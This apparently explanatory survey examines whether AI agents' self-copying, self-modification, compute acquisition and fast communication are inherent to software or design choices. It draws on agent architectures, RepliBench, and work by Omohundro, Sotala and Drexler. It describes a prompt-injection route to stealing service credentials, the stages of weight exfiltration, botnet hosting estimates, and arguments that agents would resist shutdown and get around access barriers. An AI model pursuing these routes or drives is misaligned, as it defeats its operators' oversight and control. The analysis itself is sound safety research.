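# Self-copying, self-modification, compute acquisition and fast communication in AI agents: fixed properties or design choices

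## The four properties and how AI agents run today

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, handles uncertain results and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term similarly. Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI often attribute to such agents four abilities that people lack: they can copy themselves, modify themselves, acquire computing power without a clear limit and communicate with other agents at machine speed. Some of this may follow from an agent being software, but some may exist only because of how a company built, tested or deployed the agent. In that case, the company could also remove it, though doing so would have drawbacks.

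When a programmer uses a coding assistant, they type a request into a program on a laptop, and a model in a company's data centre does the heavy computing. The company runs many copies of that model at once and starts more when demand rises, but this doesn't mean the assistant can start one itself. Whether it can depends on what the assistant consists of and where each part is located.

### One task, from request to result

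OpenAI's Codex is an assistant of this kind, and Bolin (2026) explains step by step how it works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Suppose the programmer asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software. The Codex program on the laptop puts this request into a longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may use and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The program sends the prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers. Software there turns the text into tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text), runs them through the model and turns the new tokens it produces back into text. Engineers call this step inference.

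The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, it asks to run a command that prints the README. The model can only output text, so Codex runs the command on the laptop, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request, until the model returns a closing message saying that the diagram is in place.

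A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it does with a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model is a network of connected nodes, and that training adjusts the strength of each connection, called a weight, to reduce the model's mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing. The README task does not change any of the weights.

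An instance is one running process of a model, and many instances can run from one set of weights. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model would count as a mind if any part did. To answer this, they distinguish the physical instance (a processor running the model over some period) from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware). One processor can serve several conversations in parallel, and a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then one in California. For questions about copying, the virtual instance is usually the useful one, because users interact with it and operators multiply it.

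A conversation can move between servers like this because every Codex request contains the full history, so the servers don't have to remember anything between requests. They do keep some intermediate results to avoid recomputing the unchanged part of the prompt, but losing these only makes the next request slower and more expensive. Someone who wanted to duplicate the assistant halfway through the README task would therefore need the weights, the surrounding program and the record of the conversation, but no particular machine. That record is already partly protected, because the model's reasoning from earlier steps travels in encrypted form for OpenAI's servers to decrypt.

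The scaffold, which companies also call a harness, is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant, a model without tools can only respond with text. Memory is kept in ordinary files. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. Two kinds of files carry information over from earlier sessions: instructions written by the user and notes saved by the assistant. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first, load when the next session starts.

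Finally, compute is the processing hardware and running time that a model needs. In the README task, almost all of it comes from the company rather than the laptop, and the company can ration it. Developers who build on the company's model can ration it too. For example, the software kit described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets developers control an agent's tools, permissions and cost limits from outside the agent.

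### What the operator can do and what the agent can do

The difference matters most for copying. In operator copying, people or companies start more instances of a model. In self-copying, an agent sets up a working copy of itself, with or without permission.

Operator copying is easy. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of a hosted service for long-running agents, describes a design that separates the session log, the harness, and the sandbox (a walled-off environment in which the agent runs code). To run more agents, the company starts more harnesses and connects them to sandboxes if they need any. But "operator" can cover more than one firm. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and found that nearly all of them depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. In most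 of these cases, the firm that sells the agent rents inference from the firm that holds the weights, and the agent itself is one step further removed from them.

Self-copying comes in degrees. Claude Code includes a tool for starting subagents, which take on part of a job and return a summary. A subagent normally starts fresh, but a fork starts with a copy of the conversation so far, so it counts as self-copying with permission. The agent only outputs a request for the fork. The company's software carries it out on the company's hardware, using weights the agent never touches, and the company can refuse the next request. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they write that AIs "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". That describes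 today's operators better than today's agents. The article also points to a real product, Kimi K2.5, whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents, a limit set by the product.

An agent can do more if it can reach the credentials for the service that runs it. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as those credentials. An attacker could have planted a malicious instruction in something the agent read, used the agent to get the credentials, and then opened new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials to where the model's code cannot reach them. The same barrier would apply to an agent that sought the credentials on its own. Sessions opened with stolen credentials would still run on Anthropic's service, so the company could shut them down once it noticed them.

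Risk arguments mostly concern a worse case, a copy on hardware that the operator does not control. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new hardware and keeping the copy running there for long. The five models tested managed many of these parts but posed no credible threat of completing the whole process. An agent would not need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, since anyone may download them, but it would still need machines to run them on.

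Self-modification means that an agent changes its own weights, memory, instructions or scaffold. The operator can change all of these, for example by retraining the model, rewriting the instructions, replacing the scaffold, or putting a different model behind the same product name. The agent can change some of them more easily than others. Claude Code routinely writes its own memory notes. If the user's permissions allow it to edit files, it could also alter the project instructions it will read next time and, in principle, a scaffold stored on the same laptop. The weights are in a data centre, where its ordinary tools can't reach them. A memory note affects the sessions that load it, while new weights can affect the response to any prompt.

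People often confuse self-modification with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. A company could have recursive self-improvement without any agent modifying itself, if each generation of models helped train the next and every new model were a new file that the company chose to run.

Compute acquisition means that an agent obtains hardware or running time beyond what its operator allotted. An agent already influences how much compute it uses, since a longer chain of reasoning or another hundred tool calls uses more, but a spending cap can limit this. An operator who wants more compute can buy or rent it, but an agent going beyond its cap would have to rent machines itself (which takes money and usually an identity the provider accepts), persuade someone to supply them, or break into machines that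 belong to others.

Fast communication means that agents exchange information with one another more quickly, and in larger amounts, than people could follow. Operators have less control over this property. Staufer and colleagues found support for Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, in only 6 of the 30 products, all of them for businesses. But agents can also exchange messages through any place that they can both write to and read from, such as a shared folder, even if nobody meant it as a channel. To rule out unplanned messages, an operator therefore has to consider everything the agents can access, while ruling out self-copying of the weights means guarding one file.

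### Four senses of "fixed"

People who call these properties fixed may mean any of four things, and each meaning leads to a different estimate of what it would take to remove the properties.

A property is logically necessary for intelligence if nothing could be intelligent without it. Carrying information from one step to the next is a plausible example, because an assistant that forgot the contents of the README as soon as it had read them could not add a diagram that fitted. If carrying information forward counts as self-modification, then some self-modification is unavoidable, but that does not mean an agent must be able to rewrite its weights. Self-copying is not logically necessary, because humans are intelligent and cannot copy themselves. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) contrasts humans, who take nine months to gestate and then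 close to two or three decades to become productive, with minds that run on computers, which need only the hardware for another copy.

A property may instead be necessary for digital software, intelligent or not. At first sight, one such property is that whoever holds a file of weights can copy it. A computer must read the weights to use them, and it can write whatever it reads somewhere else, unless some form of copy protection (a method that lets someone run a program but not make a second working copy) can prevent this. Even if none can, only someone with access to the file can copy it, and the coding assistant does not have that access.

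Other properties are standard in current engineering. Anthropic's engineers, for example, first put the session, the harness and the sandbox of its hosted service into one container, so a session was lost when its container failed. After they separated the parts, the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60 per cent, and the wait at the 95th percentile by more than 90 per cent. They made the change for speed and reliability, but it also made agents easier to multiply, since a session no longer depended on one irreplaceable container. An operator could go back to the older arrangement, but the service would be slower and more fragile.

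The weakest sense is that a particular test or deployment merely permits the property. Claude Code's agent teams feature, for example, lets separate sessions send messages directly to one another. Anthropic labels it experimental and leaves it off by default, but a user can switch it on to give the agents a fast channel and just as easily switch it off again. Similarly, if an experimenter hands an agent the weights, a command line and a second machine, success shows what the agent can do with that access, but not whether deployed agents have it. Deployments also vary considerably. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for 9 of the 30 agents and a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Their count relies on what companies publish, so some products may have undocumented controls.

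Three answers recur to the question of whether these properties are fixed or chosen. The first is that they are inherent. Sotala comes close to this view, treating easy copying, better communication and self-modification as advantages open to any mind that runs on a computer, with the caveat that their extent depends on the available hardware and on how easy such minds are to modify. The second is that they are design choices, because each comes from something engineers built or allowed, and engineers could build capable agents without it. The third is that developers could restrict the properties but the restrictions would not last, because anyone who dropped them would gain an advantage over those who kept them.

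## The view that these properties come with being software

People who regard the four properties as inherent usually start from the fact that a digital program does not depend on any particular machine. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton traces this to the original purpose of digital computers. Engineers designed them so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. That takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it allows exactly the same model to run on physically different hardware, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal.

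What a person has learned depends on their particular brain, and they can only pass it on by teaching, which is slow. A neural network's learning is in its weights. According to the summary of his 2025 talk on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton argued that a network can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as its connection strengths still exist somewhere. He also argued that having the learning in the weights gives networks an advantage in communication, because identical copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights.

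Only the model is immortal in this sense, because an agent halfway through a task also depends on its scaffold and the record of its conversation. Hinton accepts that engineers could stop separating software from hardware and build analogue machines that lose what they have learned when the hardware fails. His argument therefore makes immortality a property of digital computing but leaves open whether an intelligent system has to be digital.

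### Sotala's four groups of advantages

Sotala's 2012 survey describes the advantages that minds running on computers might have over humans. It covers uploads, which are human minds moved into software, and artificial general intelligence, which engineers would design from scratch. Sotala counts as an advantage anything that might give digital minds more optimisation power than humans. Optimisation power is a mind's general ability to achieve its goals, and it includes allies and resources as well as reasoning. He groups the advantages into those that come from hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the handicaps of human thinking.

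The hardware advantages come from separability, because a program can move to a better machine, while a person is stuck with one brain. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent gain in speed would give a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. Adding processors helps less predictably. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, *n* processors make it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. When nine tenths of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the program slightly less than ten times as fast, because the last tenth still has to run in sequence. Sotala argues that extra processors could still let a mind take on larger problems or weigh more considerations at once.

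Self-improvement follows from software being editable. A digital mind with access to its source code could change how it thinks or produce a modified version of itself, if it understood its own architecture well enough to choose sensible changes. Copying makes this less risky. Sotala describes a mind that creates thousands or even millions of copies, tries a different modification in each, tests them over a long period and deletes those that did not improve. To show how much algorithmic improvements can achieve, he cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. Human programmers found the algorithmic improvements, so the figure doesn't show whether a program could find similar ones in itself.

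He also warns that a mind able to rewrite its own motivations might make itself believe it is achieving its goals when it isn't, which researchers call wireheading.

Sotala counts copyability among the co-operative advantages and derives the transfer of skills from it, writing that "Copying parts of a mind is a special case of copying a whole mind." If one mind learns a skill that can be separated from the rest of that mind, every other mind can have it without studying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he adds that transferring memories directly requires a standard format, so not every pair of machine intelligences could do it. Copies of one model meet this condition automatically. They would also probably attach the same meanings to their messages,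 which is one reason Sotala expects digital minds to communicate better than people do.

Copies might co-operate perfectly. Large human groups struggle to provide things that benefit everyone, because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Sotala suggests that designers could build minds with no self-interest, especially where many copies exist and losing one would hardly affect their shared purpose.

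The human handicaps have less to do with copying and more to do with habits of thought, such as the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. For example, people asked how much a company will grow in five years may report how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind might be able to edit such habits out, and one designed from scratch might never have them.

Sotala cautions that minds may be hard to modify, and discusses the objection that intelligent behaviour may emerge from many small interactions in a way that no compact theory captures. Self-improvement would then have to proceed by trial and error, and would be slower. This objection applies much less to copying a whole mind, because someone can duplicate a file without understanding anything in it. The argument that these properties come with being software is therefore stronger for copying than for self-modification.

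Copies still need hardware to run on. Sotala estimates how many copies of a mind could run on a botnet, a network of computers that an intruder has hijacked. He starts from Folding@home, a volunteer computing project whose 290,000 machines together performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or some 3.4 billion each. If future personal computers were a hundred times as powerful and one mind needed 10¹³ operations per second, a botnet of 350,000 computers could run about 12,000 copies, each spread across roughly 29 machines. Sotala also cites a study in which the effective sizes of botnets rarely exceeded a few thousand machines. With 3,000 machines, the same arithmetic gives only about a hundred copies.

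In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe how the number of digital minds could grow rapidly by lawful means. The paper is about the moral claims digital minds might have on people, and it begins with how easily the minds could multiply. It calls fast, exact reproduction one of the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available". Manufacturers could keep building hardware as long as the minds' output covered the cost, so the population could grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stopped it. An owner who deleted one mind could immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. In this account, ordinary economic demand drives the copying, and no mind has to copy itself.

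### The argument in four premises

These authors do not all set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but for self-copying it comes to four premises:

1. A mind that runs on a general-purpose computer is data (logic).
2. Copying data costs little (engineering).
3. Whoever gains from copies will make them (incentives).
4. A capable agent is among those who gain (incentives).

If all four claims are true, a capable agent on a general-purpose computer will make copies of itself. Similar reasoning applies to the other properties. The agent can modify itself because data can be edited, and it can communicate fast because computers can send data to one another quickly. Because a program can run on any suitable machine, every such machine is potentially useful to the agent, which gives it a reason to acquire compute.

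A mind that runs as software on a general-purpose computer is necessarily data. Such a computer can run many different programs because it stores each one, along with its current state, as a pattern of bits in memory. A change in hardware design could produce another kind of machine, but any general-purpose computer would still store programs this way.

Software is easy to copy on the computers people have built so far, but that would change if engineers found a reliable form of copy protection. The ease also applies only to duplicating the file, since running a second instance takes as much compute as running the first. This is why Sotala treats hardware as the limit on how many copies can run, as do Shulman and Bostrom.

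The claim that whoever gains from copies will make them is well supported for companies, since operators already start more instances when demand rises. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes much further in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs. The company could spread the cost of training one excellent engineer over thousands of copies, so each extra engineer would cost only the compute it used. It could also duplicate a whole team that had worked well together, which human firms cannot do. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Even if he is right, the company makes the copies, so his essay supports operator copying but offers little evidence about self-copying.

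For agents, the classic argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. More resources would help it play better, so it has a reason to take them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. Omohundro predicts that such a robot, unless its designers are very careful, would break into other machines and copy itself. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that with many copies running in different places, losing one matters less, and together they may achieve more than a single system, although this depends on exactly how the robot's goal is formulated.

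Omohundro also argues that designers can't prevent self-modification simply by denying an agent access to its own code. If changing itself would serve its goals, he says, a sufficiently intelligent agent will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer on top of its code and modify that instead. He considers it hopeless to try to block every route. But the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore allows that careful design could prevent the harmful behaviour, and he expects it to do so by giving agents the right goals rather than by relying on barriers alone.

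Philosophers have since questioned whether agents will do whatever would help them achieve their goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom and later writers tend to treat as one: that gaining power would make an agent's goals more likely to come about, and that agents will actually pursue power. It presents the second as much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. The same distinction applies to copying. A spare copy on someone else's server might slightly improve the coding assistant's chance of finishing its diagram, but if the assistant also aims to stay within the user's permissions, it has a reason not to make one.

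Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He formalises it in decision theory and concludes that it is at least partly true. However, it may predict little about what an agent will do, because we cannot always tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. On his analysis, then, the premise that a capable agent gains from copies may predict little about most agents, but more about the very powerful agents described in arguments about catastrophic risk.

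The four premises also leave out access. An agent could want to copy itself but, like the coding assistant, be unable to reach its own weights. Defenders of inherence therefore have to add that a capable enough agent will gain access. Omohundro argues for this from the general advantages of intelligence but gives no example of a system that has done it. Whether an agent can gain access depends on how its abilities compare with the security around it, which being software does not determine.

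### Danaher on decisive advantage

Even if digital minds have all the advantages on Sotala's list, these may not be enough to let them overpower humanity. The philosopher John Danaher considered this question in a 2013 post, *AIs and the Decisive Advantage Thesis*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published. The thesis is that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over people. Danaher explains that two well-known arguments depend on it.

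One argument concludes that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Danaher notes that this assumes the machine beats people at everything the design work requires. The other argument concludes that humanity is probably doomed if it creates an AI that is both vastly more powerful than people and hostile to what they value. Danaher writes that without the difference in power, a hostile AI would be no more worrying than a hostile human.

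Danaher thinks Sotala makes a reasonably powerful case but doubts several parts of it. He is unsure what Sotala's estimates of the processing power that minds need are meant to show. They run up to 10¹⁴ operations per second for a designed AI and up to 10²⁵ for an upload. He points out that some of the operations involved in intelligence may not run in parallel, in which case extra processors would help less. He also questions whether perfect co-operation is so straightforward. He notes that it would depend on the algorithms the AIs used, that even ant colonies don't co-operate perfectly, and that some self-interest might be useful to a superintelligent machine.

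His most general doubt is whether these advantages are the right kind to produce an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe. He finds the link to catastrophe better supported, though he thinks both links need more work. For example, a thousand copies of an AI are more powerful than one because they can do more, but none of them is a better designer than the original. The copies might still speed up research by trying many ideas at once. By Amdahl's law, the speedup depends on how much of the research has to happen in sequence.

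## The view that these properties are design choices

Danaher questions how much these advantages would achieve. Others question whether an AI system needs them at all. In their view, developers decide whether an agent can copy itself, much as they decide whether a program can use a laptop's camera.

### The argument from brains

The simplest argument for this view is that human brains are intelligent even though nobody can copy them. A physicist can publish a proof for thousands of people to use, but she has no way to give them a copy of her brain.

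The same goes for self-modification and fast communication. The physicist's brain changes whenever she learns something, but she can't directly rewrite its connections, and she talks to her colleagues no faster than anyone else does. The argument works less well for acquiring resources, because people do gather money, equipment and other people's labour without any obvious limit. They can't add processing power to their own brains, so brains show that intelligence is possible on a fixed amount of hardware, but not that intelligent beings will stop at what they have.

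Brains may be uncopyable only for now. If the uploads in Sotala's survey ever become possible, people will be able to copy a human mind without making it any more intelligent, which supports the main point that copying depends on what a mind runs on and what tools people have. But we can learn little about today's AI from brains, because they are hard to copy due to not being digital, and the argument for inherence was about minds on general-purpose computers. Someone could agree that intelligence in general doesn't require copyability and still think that every intelligent program can copy itself.

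### Programs that reproduce themselves

Computer science seems at first to support that position. The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, implies that some programs print their own complete text. The theorem covers any computation *f* that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other data *y*. For every such *f*, there is a program *e* that, when given *y*, produces *f*(*e*, *y*). In other words, for any computation on a program's text, some program performs it on its own text. If *f* returns the text unchanged, then *e* prints its own text.

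The trick also works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will reproduce it in full. The quoted words form both halves of the result, first as the instruction and then as the text it applies to, so nothing has to contain a complete copy of itself.

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, applied the same idea to machines that build machines. He started from a puzzle. A machine tool seems to need more complexity than anything it makes, since it must hold a full description of the product as well as rules for assembling it. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce, and over time their descendants have become more elaborate. His solution was a machine with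 three parts:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description.
- The controller, C, runs B and then A, attaches the spare description to the new machine and releases it.

φ(X) denotes the description of a machine X. When the machine A + B + C is given its own description, φ(A + B + C), B copies it so that there are two. A uses up one copy while building a second A + B + C, and C attaches the other to the new machine. The result is another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which can also reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such machines, explains that using the description in two ways avoids the endless nesting. The constructor, A, interprets it as instructions, while the copier, B, duplicates it without interpreting it.

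Both results are about what somebody could build. A programmer could use Kleene's theorem to write a version of a spreadsheet program that also prints its own source code, but the theorem doesn't give existing spreadsheet programs that ability. Von Neumann's machine needs its copier, constructor and description to reproduce, and it also needs supplies. Von Neumann imagined it floating among an unlimited stock of parts and put off the problem of fuel. The machine was also hard to build. He worked out only one version in detail, on a grid of squares, and a single machine with its description took up about 200,000 squares. According to *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran even a simplified version for another forty years.

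The coding assistant has neither a description of itself nor a machine to build a copy on. Its weights aren't in the prompt and its tools can't reach them, so it can't transcribe them, just as a person can't list the strengths of the connections in their own brain. Someone might in principle design a network that outputs its own description, but there is no particular reason to expect this from a model trained to write code.

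If the assistant could read the file of weights and write to another disk, it could copy itself with an ordinary copy command and wouldn't need Kleene's construction. The theorem also doesn't help an agent that lacks this access, so it settles less than it seems to.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, points out that von Neumann considered bare self-replication trivial, since even crystals do it. He wanted machines that could evolve, and the stored description makes that possible because changes to it pass to the machine's descendants. For AI, this links self-copying to one kind of self-modification. An agent that can read its weights and run an altered version of them can do both, so an operator who denies the agent access to its weights restricts both.

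### Drexler's pool of services

The arguments so far show that an intelligent system could lack these properties, but not that anyone would want such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people would want one. Omohundro starts with an agent that has a goal, while Drexler starts with the tasks that people want done. He proposes that general intelligence could take the form of comprehensive AI services, a large pool of systems that each do particular jobs, including developing new services. Some of these systems might be agents, but the pool as a whole would not be one.

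Drexler's main example is translation. A translator turns one text into another, and then the task is over. Knowing more history, chemistry or psychology would improve the translations, but the task doesn't require a plan that extends beyond it. *Book Review* (2019), a discussion of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, extends the example to a superintelligent Google Translate. It would handle multilingual puns and know hundreds of languages, but it wouldn't try to take over the world, or even to become better at translating.

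Bostrom described human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler replies that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems. He thinks people expect AI to resemble an organism because organisms are the only intelligent things they have known. In a table comparing organisms with AI, he lists self-modification, continuous existence and acting in the wider world as necessary for organisms but optional for AI. Elsewhere he says that people determine some of a component's features from outside, including its computing resources, its communication channels and how far it can change. These features correspond closely to three of the four properties, all except self-copying.

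Copying is different because the AI services Drexler describes depend on operators being able to copy them cheaply. In the same table, new AI instances come from downloading files, and knowledge passes between systems when someone copies a model or its parameters. His account supports the view that self-copying is optional, but it gives developers no reason to stop operators from copying AI systems.

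Drexler separates learning from competence in a similar way. If an injury stopped a brilliant engineer from forming new long-term memories, we would still call her intelligent while she solved a problem in front of us. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. He also expects services to automate AI research without any one system having to rewrite itself.

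Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the expectation that intelligent systems will seek power. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is true, a very intelligent machine can have a small goal that is met once a job is done, as well as the terrible goals that people usually cite the thesis to warn about. A system that aims to finish a translation cheaply has no use for a thousand spare copies of itself, since running them would add to the cost.

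A pool of services may still be unsafe. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a single powerful agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally. He also claims that self-transforming agents would be harder to build than services and would offer little extra value. Language models have weakened that claim. OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, a month after his report, and within a few years one general model could translate, summarise and write code. Turning such a model into an agent takes little more than a scaffold with tools and a loop, as Codex shows. A prompt can also lead a language model to play a power-seeking character, even if nobody gave the model a lasting goal.

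Other parts of his account have held up better. The coding assistant works with fixed weights, and both lasting memory and messages between instances are optional. The same general model can do narrow jobs, so generality alone doesn't make it necessary to build an agent with open-ended aims.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler restates the position as a claim that intelligence is a resource rather than an entity. Evolution built self-preservation into all organisms because those without it left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks. He compares a well-designed AI system to the organisation behind a space mission. Some people draw up competing plans, others choose between them, separate teams carry out parts of the chosen plan within a budget, and others check the results. AI systems could fill many of these roles while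 humans make the important choices, and no component would need to control the whole.

Drexler grants in the essay that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would have reason to gather resources and preserve itself, so his disagreement with Omohundro is mostly about how often people will build such systems. People have little reason to build one for translation. A fund that trades shares faster than its staff can follow has more reason to give its system a broad goal, such as making as much profit as possible, because stopping for human approval would cost the fund money. In *AI Prospects*, the introduction to his series of essays, Drexler says that competition narrows the choices available in the near term. The services model shows that capable AI doesn't require open-ended agents, but some buyers may still want them.

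### The precedent from nanotechnology

Drexler had already changed his recommendations about physical machines in this way. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described molecular machines that could build copies of themselves, and warned of what might happen if they escaped control. The worst case became known as grey goo. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, the book also contained the first discussion of how to develop such machines safely. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and its partners turned later versions of these ideas into formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000.

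By 2004 Drexler was arguing that manufacturers didn't need self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) describes "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix. It argued that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to make things at the molecular scale. A factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow quickly, but no single machine would carry everything it needed to reproduce. Drexler also complained that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious questions about nanotechnology.

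The parallel with AI services is close because in both cases useful growth continues under outside direction, without a self-contained replicator. But nobody has built either the molecular replicators or the factories that would replace them, so the precedent is an argument about designs and gives no evidence that such a restriction works in practice.

Preventing self-copying may also take more work for some AI agents than for molecular machines. A molecular machine that reproduces has to carry its own constructor and copier, as von Neumann's design did, so leaving them out makes it simpler. An ordinary computer already has a copy command, so if an agent runs on the same machine as its weights and has full access to that machine, its developer must do extra work to stop it from copying them. The coding assistant is more like the factory, because someone would have to do extra work to let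 it reach its weights.

### Whether "only a permission" is a weakness

On this view, the coding assistant can't copy itself because nobody has given it the means. But people give agents broad access for convenience, sometimes including root access, which is full control of a machine. A critic might therefore want a safeguard that is harder to get around than a permission a user can grant.

It isn't obvious how a design could prevent self-copying except by withholding permission. Stopping a determined adversary from copying data is probably impossible on an ordinary computer. Encryption can make the copy useless, and fully homomorphic encryption even allows a computer to calculate with data without decrypting it. But somebody still holds the key, and keeping it from the agent is another way of withholding permission.

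Another approach is to build the limit into hardware. Companies already store cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, devices that can use a key without releasing it. A similar device could store a model's weights and run the model, but have no function for exporting them. A sceptic can say that this is still only a withheld permission, since the designer chose to leave that function out.

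The sceptic is right, but permissions differ in who can grant them and how easily. A programmer with root access to a laptop can let the coding assistant read everything on it, including the scaffold and the memory notes, but can't give it the weights because the programmer doesn't have them. If the programmer ran an open-weight model on the laptop, root access would expose the weights as well. If the weights were inside a device with no way to release them, even the device's owner couldn't grant access by changing a setting.

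On the view that self-copying is a design choice, an agent can copy itself only if it has access to its own file, a way to copy it and a machine to run the copy on. The fact that every barrier to self-copying comes down to a permission is consistent with this view. If self-copying followed from being software, withholding those permissions would not prevent it.

Withholding a permission is only as reliable a safety plan as the people and equipment that enforce it. A company might grant the access by mistake or to make the agent more useful, and an attacker might steal it. Omohundro would add that a sufficiently intelligent agent will look for a way around the barrier. On the laptop, the agent might persuade the programmer to approve one more request. If its weights were locked inside a well-made device, it would have to find a flaw in the design or get someone to open the hardware.

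## Whether a program can be made impossible to copy

A device that ran a model without ever releasing its weights would protect the model from being copied. Cryptographers set a strict standard for copy protection. In *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model*, Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba (2022) describe a vendor who gives a user an encoded program that runs on any input. The protection fails if the user can turn that program into two that both do the original's job, even if neither is an exact duplicate.

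### Why software alone cannot do it

No encoding can meet this standard on an ordinary computer. Coladangelo and colleagues call the task "trivially impossible", because the user can copy any information they receive. Suppose the vendor sends a laptop a program, a key that unlocks it and a counter that limits how often it runs. If the user copies every bit on the laptop to a second one, the second laptop will do whatever the first would have done. Checking the laptop's serial number doesn't help, because the user can run the program in an emulator, software that imitates the original machine, including its serial number.

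Encryption fails for the same reason, since the laptop needs the key to run the program and the user can copy the key too. Vendors also use obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can't work out how it works, but a user can copy the program without understanding it.

This argument assumes that the user receives everything the program needs. A company that keeps its model on its own servers avoids the problem, which is how the coding assistant's weights are kept from the programmer. The drawbacks, as Gunn and Movassagh (2025) point out in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, are that users have to contact the company for every query and the company has to run reliable servers. The argument also assumes that users can read everything stored on their own machines, which special hardware might prevent.

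### Programs that run only once

In 2008 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed that this hardware could be very simple. They introduced one-time programs, which a user can run on a single input of their choice. The user learns the output and only what that output reveals about the program.

The only hardware required is a one-time memory, a hypothetical device that holds two secret strings (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2012, *Quantum one-time programs*). When the user asks for one string, the device releases it and destroys the other.

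The rest of the construction uses a garbled circuit, a program the sender has written out as logic gates and encrypted. The sender makes two keys for each bit of the input, one for 0 and one for 1. A user with one key for every bit can work through the gates to get the output for that input, but not for any other. The sender puts each pair of keys into its own one-time memory.

Suppose the input has three bits and the user wants the result for 101. They take the "1" key from the first memory, the "0" key from the second and the "1" key from the third. To then run the program on 001, they would need the "0" key from the first memory, but that key no longer exists. The user can copy the encrypted circuit as often as they like, but the copies are useless without fresh keys.

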